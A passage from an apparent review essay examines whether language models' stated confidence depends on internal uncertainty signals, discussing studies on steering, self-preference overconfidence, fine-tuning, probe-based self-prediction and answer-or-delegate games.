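Singh and colleagues use the term more strictly. They require a second-order process to represent the answering process and attribute something to it, for example that it was a guess. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can use the values in its memory and also obtain and act on descriptions of them. In another of their examples, a simple rule outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state exceeds a certain size. The rule could be reliable and depend directly on the state without representing the state as anything.

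An assessment of the answer "Canberra" can be second-order in the weaker sense but not in the stricter one. It may represent only that Canberra fits the question, which is a fact about Australia. Similarly, a teacher who marks a pupil's answer uses a process separate from the one that produced it, but the teacher isn't introspecting. Singh and colleagues don't offer a direct test for the stricter sense, and they say that even success in their own experiment wouldn't establish it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also leave open whether the process they found is introspection in a stronger sense.

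### When the answer belongs to someone else

If Gemma assesses whatever answer it reads, it should be as confident in another speaker's "Canberra" as in its own. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues always presented the answer as Gemma's, so they didn't test this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six open models, including Gemma 3 27B, multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared in the model's own part of the conversation in one version and in the user's part in the other.

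All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own than when it came from the user. When they gave their confidence as a percentage, the average difference was 18 percentage points, and for Gemma 3 27B it was 32. Because the models were overconfident in general, their lower confidence in the user's answers was also better calibrated.

So the models treat the two speakers differently, but this isn't evidence that they monitor their own answering. The researchers tried every option for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the models would never have chosen many of them. A model that compared a planted answer with its own earlier states should often have rejected it as not its own. Instead, putting answers in the model's part of the conversation was enough to raise its average confidence in them, and any reader can see whose part an answer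 is in. People have a similar bias in favor of options they've chosen. The researchers changed only the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether the signal at Gemma's line break works differently for a user's answer.

### Moving the report without moving the doubt

A confidence report can have an internal cause that carries no information about whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a compact circuit inside the models it studied. The circuit made the reports worse, and intervening on it substantially improved their calibration.

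*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gives another reason for caution, because its steering targeted only the signal for stated confidence, which lies almost at right angles to the signal for accuracy. To find the direction of stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the same questions under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then compared the hidden states when the model reported high and low confidence. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction lowered its average stated confidence on exam questions from 49% to 19%, or raised it to 88%.

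This method compares hidden states for the same question, so the topic stays fixed while the prompt's instruction about how confident to be varies. The resulting direction may control how confident the model sounds and have little to do with its uncertainty about the answer. The models also rated their confidence in these tests without answering the questions. When Miao and Ungar had them do both at once, stronger steering reduced accuracy.

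The vector used to steer Gemma has a related weakness. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues built it by comparing high and low confidence among correct answers, so they selected it for its relation to the report, not to accuracy, much as Cortese and colleagues did with brain activity. Probes at the line break could detect whether an answer was right, but so could probes at the next token, where steering had no effect. Gemma's reports separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so something that causes the reports must carry relevant information, but the experiments don't isolate it. The researchers also don't report asking the steered model for unrelated ratings, which would show whether the vector simply favors low labels.

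Intervening on a state can change a report that is a poor measure of that state, as *Don't Ask* shows with ratings of emotion-like states. Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But in only 9 of the 32 was a rating more closely associated with its own state than with any of three others. For example, a model's rating of its happiness could follow its level of interest.

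### Does training strengthen the link?

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) examines the effects of further training. Its hypothesis is that models already have weak internal signals of their uncertainty, and that training connects these signals to confidence reports and decisions.

The study had Llama 3.1 8B state its confidence on multiple-choice questions. In a separate run, the model answered the questions directly, and the study measured its uncertainty by the spread of its probabilities over the options. Even before fine-tuning, the stated confidence matched this uncertainty better than chance. The match improved with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and again with training for the task.

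The model also played a game in which it could answer a question or delegate it. Training on the game improved its confidence reports as well, although the training labels were only "answer" and "delegate". Those labels can't have taught the model which confidence to state in words or numbers, so the two tasks must share something that the training improved. That could be a signal of uncertainty, or it could be knowledge of which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

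Two further results support the explanation that the reports depend on an internal signal. After training, the model's uncertainty was easier to recover from the hidden states behind its confidence reports. And when the researchers altered relevant directions in the hidden states, the reports changed while the accuracy of the answers stayed largely the same, so damage to the model's knowledge alone doesn't explain the change. This is the most direct evidence that training can strengthen the link between a confidence report and an internal signal. However, the training concerned the model's own uncertainty and its choice to delegate, not how well its reports informed a listener.

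### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Rewarding a model for predicting its accuracy comes closer to what a listener wants. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The training penalized the squared difference between prediction and result, which resembles the scoring rules that can stand in for a listener. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

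Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and the correlation with accuracy was only 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the models never stated these estimates. A probe trained together with each model read them from its final layer. The improvement therefore reflects both the training and the switch from words to a probe, and it doesn't show that a model could have put the estimate into words. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so strictly speaking, each one predicted the accuracy of the model it had been before.

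The researchers then asked what the trained estimate follows. One candidate is accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Another is output consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. For a question with *M* options, they define it as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets the same. Suppose a model with four options gives 90% to "Sydney", 10% to "Canberra" and nothing to the other two. Its consistency is 0.77, but its accuracy is only 0.10.

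The estimate followed one or the other, depending on the questions. The table gives the estimate's correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, when it was trained and tested on the same subject.

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the estimate was close to the truth when the model was reliably right and far too high when it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The arithmetic test resembled the training questions much more closely than the medical test did. When the researchers gave science or medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the models' estimates followed consistency instead of accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, estimates moved away from accuracy and toward consistency as the questions became less similar to the training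 data.

Yax and colleagues call the tracking of consistency a first-person form of metacognition, because the model detects a property of its own state. They call the tracking of accuracy third-person, because the model has learned from its record how well it does on familiar topics, as an observer could. One trained model can apparently do some of both. The two forms correspond to the speaker who notices another city competing with their answer and the speaker who knows that such answers are right four times in five.

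Some evidence supports the first-person reading. The tracking of consistency carried over from arithmetic to medicine, where a rule about arithmetic topics would be of little use. It also persisted when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, while the tracking of accuracy largely disappeared, so the probe wasn't simply picking up answer probabilities that the model was about to output. However, the evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the model's consistency to see whether the estimate would change too. Ghosh and colleagues also found that simple word counts can predict much of a model's inconsistency on factual questions, so a model might predict its own inconsistency from the wording.

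On unfamiliar questions, the models trained on the facts still gave high estimates for errors they made consistently, even though a reward based on the facts favors reporting low confidence in a wrong answer such as "Sydney", however consistently the model gives it. Training aimed at accuracy may therefore produce reports that are closer to the model's internal confidence than to the truth, at least on questions unlike those used in training.

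### Acting on confidence without reporting it

A model may also use a signal of doubt without putting it into words. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a game in which the model is never asked how confident it is. The game was inspired by experiments in which animals can opt out of difficult trials. The model is first shown how a teammate did on 50 questions. It can then answer each new question itself or leave it to the teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's correct answers.

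Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini released between early 2024 and August 2025. Separate tests had shown which questions each model could answer. If a model can detect its own doubt, it should delegate the questions it can't answer more often than the ones it can. But a model could produce the same pattern by delegating whatever looks difficult, so Ackerman controlled for the topic, the length of the question and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many educated people would know the answer.

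The remaining effect was weak. The correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it reached at most 0.3. This measure is demanding, because a model could use its doubt well and still score low if its doubt predicted its errors poorly. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with how widely the model's answer probabilities had been spread in the earlier test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which still leaves about three quarters of the remaining variation in its decisions unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, and many relied more on how difficult a question looked.

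Newer models generally did better, so current ones may exceed these figures. But the controls can't cover every visible sign of difficulty. Ackerman (2026) acknowledges this in a later conference presentation and adds that models may have learned about their own abilities in fine-tuning. A model that had learned it was poor at organic chemistry could delegate such questions without detecting any doubt.

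Words of doubt can also influence whether a model delegates when they are unrelated to its actual doubt. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let models reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into the reasoning. The models continued from there and chose whether to answer or to call a tool for help.

In nine open models on two tasks, the models called the tool more often with the sentence of doubt than with the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. A median of 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model got help with a question it couldn't answer alone or answered one that it could without help. If the changes had been random, the share would have been only 2 points lower.

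The researchers chose the sentence without regard to the model's knowledge, so the study doesn't test whether models' own expressions of doubt are grounded. Saxena and Upadhyay make no claim about introspection. But the results show that a model's later behavior isn't good evidence that a statement of doubt was true. If a model writes "I'm not sure" and then looks up the answer, it may have done so because it had written that sentence. Similarly, a model that reasons aloud may base its final "80%" on such a sentence, in which case the report depends on text that any reader could use.

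### The gap in the evidence on listener-trained models

No known experiment has intervened on the hidden states of a model trained with a listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured how their trained speakers behaved and how listeners responded, but these measurements can't show whether the speakers' hedges depend on an internal signal.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's answers and hidden states before and after training with a reward for calibrated confidence. Most of the model's errors came with high confidence before training and with low confidence afterward. The hidden states at the token for the confidence level also became more orderly and fell more smoothly along a line from low to high. The paper interprets this change as the sharpening of a structure the model already had.

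This evidence is observational, though, and some order in these hidden states is expected. The model computes its confidence level directly from them, so states that lead to different levels must differ, whatever caused them. A speaker that had learned to base its confidence on the topic could show the same smooth line. To test whether the reports depend on an internal signal of doubt instead, researchers would have to change that signal earlier in the computation, in versions of the model from before and after training.

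Interventions on three models from different companies suggest that they assess an answer right after it, without being asked, so other models of similar design probably do too. Communicative training could then use an existing assessment instead of creating one. The study of Llama 3.1 8B shows that fine-tuning can strengthen this kind of connection between an assessment and a report. But most of these models have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and it isn't safe to assume that larger ones report their states better. In *Don't Ask*, the link between ratings and the states that preceded the question didn't improve as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

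Listener training may also require a different signal. In the experiments on Gemma, researchers asked the model for its confidence after it had answered, and its report depended on a state that forms only once the answer is complete. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained their speakers on whole responses, which can express doubt before giving the answer, as in "It might be Canberra, but I'm mostly guessing". An assessment made after "Canberra" can't cause the earlier words "It might be". A speaker that hedges in advance would have to detect its uncertainty before giving the answer, at a stage where the interventions on Gemma had no effect on its report, or else base the hedge on the topic.
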